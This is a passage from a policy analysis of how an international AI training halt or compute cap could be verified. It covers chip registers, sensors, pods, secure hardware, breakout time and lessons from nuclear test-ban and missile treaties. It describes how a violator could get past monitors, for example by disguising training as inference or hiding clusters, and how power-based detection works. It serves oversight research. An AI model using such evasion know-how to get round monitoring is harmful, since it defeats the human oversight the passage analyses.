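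Anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. This keeps students, hobbyists and most small businesses out of the system, but it complicates inspections at declared sites. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could complete more than three runs of that size a day, or about 1,250 a year. Inspectors would have to check that these were separate runs and not parts of a single large one.

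Developers may train new models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if American and Chinese inspectors approve, which leaves room for some useful development. Inspectors read the code and data under supervision and may not remove storage devices. They also agree in advance on the small changes a developer may make during training. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an international airport.

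The exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations exist because a narrow system can be valuable without making general-purpose AI more capable. Some exempted runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could not tell whether a run is lawful from the amount of computation alone. The network's design may not be enough either, because a network for reading medical scans can share much of its design with one for writing essays. Inspectors would have to look at the training data, and probably test the finished model, to see whether it was limited to its declared purpose.

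Owners may also keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job, or if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Two standard servers with eight H100s each just fit within the limit. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack exceeds it, and so does every supercomputer, including those that do no AI work. Nobody inspects clusters within the limit, but governments must make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and notice when someone assembles a larger one.

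### Counting and watching the chips

Inspectors at a declared site would start by counting chips, then compare a random sample with a register supplied by the owner's government. The register lists the chips' type, number, serial numbers and connections, and the government updates it at least every 90 days.

The number of chips inspectors must check depends on how small a loss they need to detect. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site that should have 10,000, checking about 30 at random gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss. If only 17 are missing, the smallest number of H100s that an owner must declare, inspectors would have to check about 1,600 for the same chance.

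Cameras and exit controls reduce the need for such large counts. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras facing the chips, to see whether anyone removes, adds or alters one. The draft requires 14 days' notice before an owner moves any chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

Inspectors can count the chips to confirm that they are present, but not to learn what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could provide evidence of this without relying on the chips themselves. Analog sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would be the most informative, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware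 to fit them.

Accurate measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Owners would also worry that a device supplied by a rival government could spy on them or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, public design, and that owners take some of the devices apart to check them.

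### Telling inference from training

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors have to tell them apart by how the chips behave. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the chips busy. It then writes one token at a time, and the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory. Power readings may reveal these stages. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could probably make training look like inference by running it about 20% less efficiently, a loss that a determined government could easily accept.

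Temporary access to the code would make this deception harder. An inspector would read the code while the site runs an approved model, and record the power use and network traffic. After that, the inspector would compare new readings with these and look at the code again only if they didn't match. The baseline readings would have to be retaken after every major change to the company's software, and the inspector would need to be sure that the code they were shown was the code running on the chips.

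Inspectors could also try to make large training runs impractical. In a large run, groups of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, while chips that answer questions in text need to send little more than the text itself. A site could therefore divide its chips into pods of 128, for example, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. However, the slow connections might prevent some lawful services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make the restriction ineffective.

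Pods would help inspectors much more under a high cap than under a halt. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a pod of 128 H100s would need more than 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about 229 days to reach 10^24 and 23 days to reach 10^23, the draft's limit on further training of an old model. If the slow connections kept pods from working together, inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^27 could largely ignore what each pod was doing. Under a halt, they would need to know, and reinforcement learning would make the pods' activity harder to interpret because much of it is inference.

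### Re-running work and building checks into chips

If an owner declares that its chips ran a particular model, inspectors can check this by repeating a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. Researchers first proposed this for training, but Baker and colleagues think it could work for inference too. The owner would have to save some of its customers' requests and the model's answers, which could include medical questions or company secrets. The machines would have to keep this material from the inspectors' governments.

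Chips could eventually supply evidence about their own work. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could sign a record of the code and data behind each result. No outside sensor could provide such a complete record, but existing security features are probably too weak to resist a state that owns the chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

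A cheaper option might be to add a secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. They estimate two to five years for the wider group of such devices.

### What inspectors could use now

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, of how long each method would take to develop.

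| Method | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Under 1 year | Owners must admit inspectors |
| Joint control of entrances and exits | Under 2 years | Owners must share control of security |
| Slow connections between pods | Under 1 year | A pod can still do smaller training runs |
| Power and network patterns, with temporary access to code | Under 2 years | An owner may show false code |
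| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the machines |
| Chips made only for inference | 1–4 years | Owners may adapt them for training |
| Secure processors and tamper-proof cases | 2–5 years | Factories must make them in large numbers |

These times count from the start of serious work. When Scher and colleagues published their draft a year later, they knew of no significant progress on mechanisms built into chips and still expected these mechanisms to take two to five years.

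*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would need specialised verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all parties had checked. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that armed forces use AI for secret work.

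AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more optimistically that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the hardware.

The two views differ mainly in how much access they expect inspectors to have. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace missing technology, because an inspector who can read all the code needs sensors less. A company supervised by its own government might have to accept that much access. A government that runs military work on the same chips probably would not accept it, and the draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues' estimate is therefore the safer guide for an agreement between rivals.

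Even that estimate may be optimistic for a halt with a low limit. Baker and colleagues give no timetable, but they designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that smaller uses could fall within the measurement error. Under the draft, training on 100 H100s could break the ban in less than ten months, and those chips would provide 1% of the computing power at a site with 10,000 chips. Only network taps and mechanisms inside the chips seem likely to be thorough enough to detect activity on this scale.

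### Switching the chips off

The simplest alternative is to cut power to the chips. Staff disconnect them from the grid and backup supplies, and inspectors confirm that the chips stay off by visiting, reading power meters and perhaps taking thermal images. The inspectors also need to know about any generators on the site. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable even if every other method leaves doubts, since a site's operator can cut power to all its chips from one point.

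To verify a shutdown, inspectors would not need access to code or customers' data, and would not have to tell inference from training. The draft falls back on a shutdown at any site where inspectors cannot be sure enough how the owner uses its AI chips.

A worldwide shutdown would deprive people of existing AI systems as well as new ones. Businesses would lose coding tools and customer services, and Scher and Thiergart warn that AI may by then support critical services. Cutting power to a whole building would also stop any ordinary computing there, so they advise against housing AI and ordinary computing together. Medical projects and AI safety researchers would lose their chips, although MIRI wants a halt largely to give those researchers more time.

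The idle hardware would also be worth about $600 billion, based on a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents and Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Countries would have less reason to join, because they could not keep their chips running in return for accepting inspectors.

The parties could limit these losses by keeping smaller sites switched off and letting the largest data centres run existing models under inspection. Fewer sites would then need close supervision, but the economic benefit that remained would depend on how many of the world's AI chips the largest sites held.

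### The cost of covering smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the limit on training falls, because more owners have enough chips to break a lower limit. They cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which is the best available guide to the number of sites. The table adds a rough staffing figure based on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of placing two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

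| Smallest site covered | Power | Data centres worldwide | Inspectors, at two per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | 670–2,650 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | 20,000–60,000 |

Covering the smaller sites would multiply the number of buildings by roughly 8 to 90. Two inspectors could not watch a site day and night, and the number of inspectors would double if the United States and China each insisted on sending two of their own. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It had 280 active inspectors in 2021 and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor the facilities between visits. An agency that covered only sites above 10 megawatts might be several times larger than the IAEA. One that kept inspectors at every site above 0.1 megawatts would have no close precedent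 in arms control.

These figures are only a rough guide to how much inspection a halt would need. They count data centres of every kind, and only a small fraction of those are likely to contain AI chips. A site without any might need one visit and an occasional check. But Pilz and Heim probably missed some large company-owned and Chinese sites, and the industry has grown quickly since 2023. Their figures also exclude sites below 0.1 megawatts, which could still hold several times the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored.

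Moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce the cost of checking, and the draft lets the technical body require a country to do this. A university with 20 H100s might have to send them to a commercial data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since cloud customers already work this way. It would still be a concern for owners who keep their own chips to protect confidential data, and some data centres would need more space before they could take the chips.

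### Why MIRI keeps the 16-chip line

MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They give several reasons for setting the threshold at 16, including that it fits the limits on training.

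Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which a training run needs approval. They need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and someone might detect it. Scher and colleagues also think so few chips probably pose little risk as long as the ban on research holds.

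If MIRI raised the monitoring threshold to a cluster size that inspectors could find, smaller clusters that could still break the ban within months or weeks could lawfully go unmonitored. Their owners could prepare a forbidden training run without first breaking any rule on declaring chips.

A limit below 16 H100s would affect more people and be even harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. The technical body could lower the limit to eight if 16 proved too dangerous.

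The rule would have some effect even without reliable inspections. Anyone who kept 100 undeclared chips after the deadline would already be in breach, so an employee could report the breach, or a seller's records could reveal it, before any training began. Most companies would probably obey. But the rule gives other governments little protection against a state that hides many small clusters, and they could not treat a lack of reports as evidence that no hidden clusters existed.

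A training cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a much higher size threshold for inspection. Even 10,000 undeclared H100s would take years to reach the cap, so inspectors could concentrate on sites above 10 megawatts if they could make sure that nobody linked several smaller sites together. If the agreement also restricted further training of existing models, they would have to watch smaller sites again.

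## Breakout time under a halt and under a cap

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from what an agreement permits to a dangerous capability. The longer it is, the more time inspectors have to catch a violation, even one they missed at first.

### The one-year target for Iran

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share to about 90% for a weapon.

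In early 2015, American officials thought Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in two to three months. Under the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the framework for that year's nuclear deal, that time would lengthen to at least a year and stay there for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. It would also stop enriching above 3.67% and limit its research on better centrifuges. An AI agreement could place roughly equivalent limits on chips, existing models, the size of training runs and research.

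According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the one-year estimate covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. By May 2025, American defence intelligence put the breakout time at probably less than a week. Even a return to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. The deal is effectively no longer in force.

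### Chips, methods and training time

Barnett and Scher define breakout time for AI as "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest". It has three parts:

- **Gathering chips.** A state with large data centres already has them. Others would have to obtain chips and house them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site.
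- **Obtaining missing methods.** This takes no time if a company already knows how to build the dangerous model and lacks only permission. If nobody knows how, it could take years.
- **Training.** The time depends on the computation required and the number of chips.

A violator can gather chips and work on methods at the same time, so the total is roughly the longer of those two plus the training. An agreement gives adequate warning only if:

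breakout time > time to detect the breach + time to respond

Under the MIRI draft, the other parties would respond to a violation by trying to stop the violator, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, the other country instead restarts its own AI development. Restarting may protect that country's position in a race, but it would not prevent the violator from building something dangerous.

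### Switching a data centre to training

Suppose a state expels inspectors and switches its H100s from inference to training. The chips are already networked for a large run, and the state has the code and data. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 293 days with 100,000 H100s, or 29 days with a million.

Suppose also, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at 2 × 10^27 FLOP of total training. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the state could already have a lawful model trained up to the cap. Under a halt, its best model might have used 10^26 FLOP.

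| Agreement | Training still needed | With 100,000 H100s | With 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 293 days | 29 days |
| Halt, chips still running | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 556 days | 56 days |
| Halt, chips and factories removed | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | Perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, then 556 days | Perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, then 56 days |

In this example, a halt that leaves the chips running nearly doubles the breakout time, because the violator has more training to do before its model becomes dangerous. The benefit depends on how much training compute a dangerous model takes. If the danger began at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a state with a million chips would need three days under the cap and 29 under the halt. If it began at 10^28, the state would need 263 and 290 days, so the choice of agreement would hardly affect training time.

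A halt would also let inspectors act on evidence from earlier in a training run. A million H100s would pass the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes, so almost the whole run would be a clear violation. Under the cap, the same chips could lawfully train a new model for 29 days, and inspectors would have to know the total compute used to tell when the run became illegal. A 30% error in that total would equal nearly nine days of training.

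The example also assumes that methods do not improve, which favours the cap. If research continued and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the dangerous level would drop from 2 × 10^27 to 10^27 FLOP in less than eight months. A developer could then reach it without breaking the cap. A halt with effective research restrictions would prevent or at least delay this.

Neither agreement gives much warning if an existing model needs only a little more training to become dangerous. A million H100s could do 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning in about three days. Pulling the chips out of service would help, but switching them off would not, since a state that had expelled the inspectors could turn them back on.

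### Open and secret breakout

Expelling inspectors is an open breakout. The other parties would know almost at once, so they could use nearly all the breakout time to respond. A secret breakout, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls a "sneak-out", uses hidden facilities or disguises forbidden work at declared ones. Most of the breakout time may pass before anyone notices.

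An open violator can use every chip it owns. In the example, the other parties would have eight weeks to respond under a halt, which is little time for sanctions to change a government's mind, so they might have to consider sabotage or force almost immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They rely instead on enforcement and on keeping chips away from states outside the agreement.

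A secret project would usually have fewer chips. Under the halt, it would need about a year and a half with 100,000 hidden H100s, or about 15 years with 10,000. But Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If one state held them all and could run them as one cluster, its secret breakout would be as fast as an open one.

A state could also secretly train on declared chips that are supposed to be doing inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that looks for the pattern of large-scale training in power readings taken at least twice a second. Harmless work sets off an alarm in 1% of short measurement periods. The best-disguised training set off alarms several times as often, so the difference becomes clear over a long enough run. At a rate of 3%, for example, inspectors would expect 30 alarms in 1,000 periods instead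 of 10.

The minority of disguises that made detection harder also slowed the training or made the model learn less efficiently, which lengthens the breakout. With the 20% loss of efficiency that Scher and Thiergart mention, the state in the example would need about 70 days instead of 56. This method is useful mainly under a halt, because under a cap a site that is training a model may not be breaking any rule.

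A state might also withdraw lawfully. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre and catch up with the members. In the example, if the withdrawing state kept to the limits during those months, the others would have about six months before it reached the dangerous level. Longer notice would give them more warning, but would also slow each member's response to an outside threat.

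*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that a well-designed agreement relying on verification alone would probably be more stable, even though a member could defect suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This is reassuring if the main fear is losing a race, but much less so for MIRI, which expects superintelligence to be disastrous whoever builds it.

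### MIRI's decision to leave the chips in place

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft may leave too short a breakout time. A country that ignored the agreement could use its existing chips to move quickly, and others might be unable to stop it. If the parties decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give other countries far more time to intervene.

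Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and because they think a less costly agreement is more likely to win political support. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state, but they admit that they may not have found the best balance.

Their optimism depends more on enforcement than on verification. In the example of an open breakout, better sensors would add almost nothing to the eight weeks. Governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond and who could order the response.

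Inspectors could remove only the chips they knew about, and a hidden cluster would give its owner a greater advantage if nobody else had one. The decade-long estimate therefore applies only to a state with no chips left, and only if the chip factories are gone too. If the factories stayed open, a violator that controlled them could replace its chips much sooner.

### Why the time can shrink during a halt

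Breakout time shrinks during a halt if countries keep installing chips, even though their AI models are frozen. Gan models a country that is six months behind the leader when both pause. If it secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect the breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

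In this model, compute doubles every six months during the pause. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the problem and did not estimate them from real national programmes. The catch-up time is the time needed to reach the leader, which may differ from the time needed to reach a dangerous capability. But having more chips shortens both times in a later violation.

A follower also needs less time to catch up when its resources are similar to the leader's. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability would need 4.4 months to catch up. American and Chinese negotiators therefore could not assume that a pause that suited a large American lead would still work once China had nearly caught up.

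Gan's example also shows the difference between discouraging a violation and preventing one. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for. Making cheating unprofitable on average would be inadequate for governments that think one successful project could kill everyone.

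Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would pause software progress from about 2030 but let total compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The additional compute could help with safety research, but it would greatly speed up AI development if the deal collapsed. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in chips would shorten the 56 days to about 13 hours.

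The plan would make the increase in compute reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that each side could use to destroy the compute its rival had added since the deal. If the switches worked, a collapse of the deal would return both sides to roughly the number of chips they had at the start. But a state planning to leave would have a strong reason to disable the switches first, and it would have the chips in its possession.

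### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal posted online in September 2026 would base the agreement on breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Authorities would estimate this time and set limits to keep it at two to three years or more. Dangerous AI here means a system that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. Authorities could allow a stronger model if they also reduced the number of chips each organisation could hold. They could tighten either limit if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

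The proposal rests on the idea that AI progress speeds up near the dangerous level, because better models help to build their successors. A higher limit would therefore leave disproportionately less warning. Gan's model, which is based on a similar assumption, shows how large the effect could be. At full speed, development takes 18 months to cover the model's capability scale, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. A limit set halfway would leave about three months of warning at that speed, compared with nine if progress were steady.

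That result follows from Gan's assumptions that research becomes ten times as productive over the scale and that compute grows steadily. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic gives the idea some support, although AI systems were still poor at inventing new training methods in late 2026. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Even with steady progress, a higher limit would leave less warning.

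The target of two to three years is meant to allow for error. The proposer would rather aim for three years and turn out to have one than aim for one and have four months. This is a sensible reason for a margin, but the time needed depends on the violation. One year might be ample for responding to an open breakout if governments were ready to act, while three might be too short to find a small hidden laboratory.

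Meeting the target would also require a state to give up most of its chips. The proposer thinks AI is only one to two years from fully automating its own improvement at current rates, so freezing today's models would not be enough. In the worked example, a state with a million H100s could keep no more than about 76,000 of them if its breakout under a halt had to take two years.

The proposer would also delete the weights of some existing models, including at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, to gain time by leaving a violator with less to start from. Iran similarly lengthened its breakout time under a 2013 interim nuclear deal by diluting or converting its uranium enriched to 20%. Unlike uranium, however, weights can be copied, so a developer could keep a hidden copy.

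Deletion would leave the best downloadable models in circulation, and the proposer estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leading ones. Developers would also remember how they had built the deleted models. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about 29 days. Deleting such a model would therefore delay its developer by only a few weeks unless the developer also lost its chips. Deletion would do more to stop thieves and less experienced states, which could no longer steal the model and could not easily train their own.

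### Why AI is harder to estimate than uranium

Uranium enrichment also gets faster towards the end, although the proposer contrasts it with AI by saying that each kilogram takes the same work as the last. Reaching 20% uranium-235 takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%, according to the Arms Control Association. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of other uranium, and by 20% only four of those 140 kilograms remain. The important difference is that engineers can calculate this acceleration in advance, while nobody has a comparable formula for AI research.

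Nuclear analysts also have an agreed figure for how much material a bomb requires, inspectors' measurements of the stockpile and years of data on Iran's oldest centrifuges. Even so, estimates of Iran's breakout time in mid-2020 ranged from three to six months, partly because analysts knew less about the newer machines. Analysts of AI would have to guess how much training makes a model dangerous, which methods a violator already has and how much its existing models could speed up the work.

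Nuclear breakout time also covers only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn that material into a weapon, which American officials in 2022 thought would take about a year, though it could have done some of that work while producing the material. An AI developer has no comparable step after training, because it can immediately run the finished model on the chips that trained it. If governments overestimate the breakout time, no later stage gives them extra time to respond.

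## What arms control shows about total bans and numerical limits

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for the choice between a total ban and a numerical limit, because negotiators have agreed to both. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing weapons underground up to a yield of 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. Governments check underground testing under both treaties mainly with seismometers, which they use to estimate the yield of explosions under the first and to detect whether any took place under the second.

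### Measuring tests near 150 kilotons

Seismometers all over the world pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, so neither side could have hidden one. The two governments argued about size instead. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how American analysts estimated it. They averaged the strength of the seismic waves at many stations to get a magnitude, and then used a formula of this kind:

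magnitude = A + B × log(yield in kilotons)

The value of A depends on the rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries it well. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives A as 4.05 for Nevada and 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, with B at 0.75 for both. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1, and the Nevada formula would put its yield at roughly 510 kilotons.

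American officials knew they had to correct for this. But in 1977 their scientific advisers recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Correcting for only half the difference between the two values of A would make a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan look like one of about 280 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the geological error for false claims of cheating.

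Random error in the yield estimates added to the confusion. Officials put it at a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of the tests a country conducts exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many exceeded it. The study concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

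The measurement error was also of little use to a cheater, who could not know whether it would make a test look larger or smaller. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less.

President Reagan wanted a different method, in which a cable is buried in a hole beside the bomb and records how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, cable measurements put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. The American government said the test was lawful, and it may well have been, since the cable method had an error of about 30%. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty entered into force that December.

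Much of this dispute was avoidable. Under the treaty, each side was to give the other the true yields of two tests from each testing area, which would have corrected most of the geological error. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States delayed for years. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the agencies judging whether the treaty could be verified did not want further limits on testing. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a numerical limit cannot be verified. It is better evidence that a government with other reasons to distrust an agreement can turn a measurement error into an accusation.

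### A ban on all tests and the smallest explosions

Under the 1996 treaty, nobody has to show whether an explosion was 140 or 160 kilotons, because both would be violations. But monitors have to detect much smaller explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes and mine blasting. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) calls this treaty "far more difficult to monitor" than its predecessors. It estimates that each time the smallest yield of interest halves, analysts have 1.7 times as many natural events to identify. At that rate, lowering the smallest yield from 150 kilotons to one would multiply the number of events by about 46.

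The table gives some published estimates of how small an explosion monitors can find.

| Source | Task | Smallest yield |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | Monitor the Soviet Union with high confidence, even if it tries to hide tests | 10 kilotons |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Detect an unconcealed explosion with distant stations | About 200 tonnes |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Detect one with stations within 1,600 kilometres | About 20 tonnes |
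| National Research Council, 2012 | Detect one at a known test site | About 5 tonnes |

A violator could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that this can make the yield seem up to 70 times smaller in salt and 20 to 40 times smaller in hard rock. Even so, the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concludes that a violator in most of the northern hemisphere's large landmasses would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10%.

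Some nuclear experiments release no more energy than a few hundredths of a pound of TNT, too little for any of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring technologies to detect. The parties understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, so an experiment that stops just short of one is lawful. In 2020, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reported American claims that Russian and Chinese activities were inconsistent with this "zero-yield" standard.

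In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, said its instruments had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far too small for it to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. A later reanalysis, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), began with three possibilities: a test too small for the network, a test that analysts missed, or no test at all.

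American officials gave the event a magnitude of about 2.75. By the National Research Council's formulas, an unmuffled explosion of that magnitude at Lop Nur would have had a yield of roughly 5 to 20 tonnes. If China had muffled it in hard rock, the yield could have been from 100 to 800 tonnes. The signal could also have come from a natural earthquake.

The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Governments are still working on how to detect muffled tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment to improve detection.

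The total ban therefore replaced a dispute about the size of large explosions with one about whether small explosions happened at all. A total ban is harder to verify completely, but the violations that go undetected are less important. Liang cites the 2012 study, according to which tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and tests of up to a kiloton could improve some designs. The National Academies judge that monitoring would still inhibit the development of new types of strategic weapon.

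The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a middle course in which the parties could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, build a network designed to monitor down to one or two, and lower the limit as they gained experience. The office thought a total ban could also be adequate if its benefits outweighed the harm from any tests too small to find.

### Eliminating a class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. There were about 2,700, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*.

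Until July 1987, Moscow wanted to keep 100 warheads in Asia, enough for about 33 of its three-warhead SS-20 missiles. Reagan said that month that giving up these warheads would make verification easier (Reagan Library, 1987). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*, his secretary of state, George Shultz, also thought a total ban would be easier to police than a numerical limit.

The SS-20 was especially hard to count because it travelled on a truck. If the Soviet Union could keep 33 of them, a photograph of one would not be evidence of a violation, and two photographs might show the same missile in different places. The Soviet Union would also need crews, spare parts and test flights for its lawful missiles, and could use these to support hidden ones. Once a total ban took effect, one photograph of an SS-20 outside the agreed elimination process would be evidence of a violation.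 The American draft of September 1987, also in the Reagan Library, banned production, modernisation and flight tests as well as requiring elimination. A country could still hide a few old missiles, but it would struggle to keep them reliable without testing them.

People who made this argument often had other reasons to want a total ban. Edward Rowny, an adviser to Reagan, recalled in an account published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China pressed Moscow by arguing that "zero was easier to verify than some finite number". Both countries were within range of the Soviet missiles in Asia. Their motives don't make the reasoning wrong, and mobile missiles were hard to count.

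The ban still required a great deal of inspection. In the first three years, 129 American teams watched missiles being destroyed, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was a particular problem because it had made the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a larger missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to make sure that nobody was smuggling out an SS-20 inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

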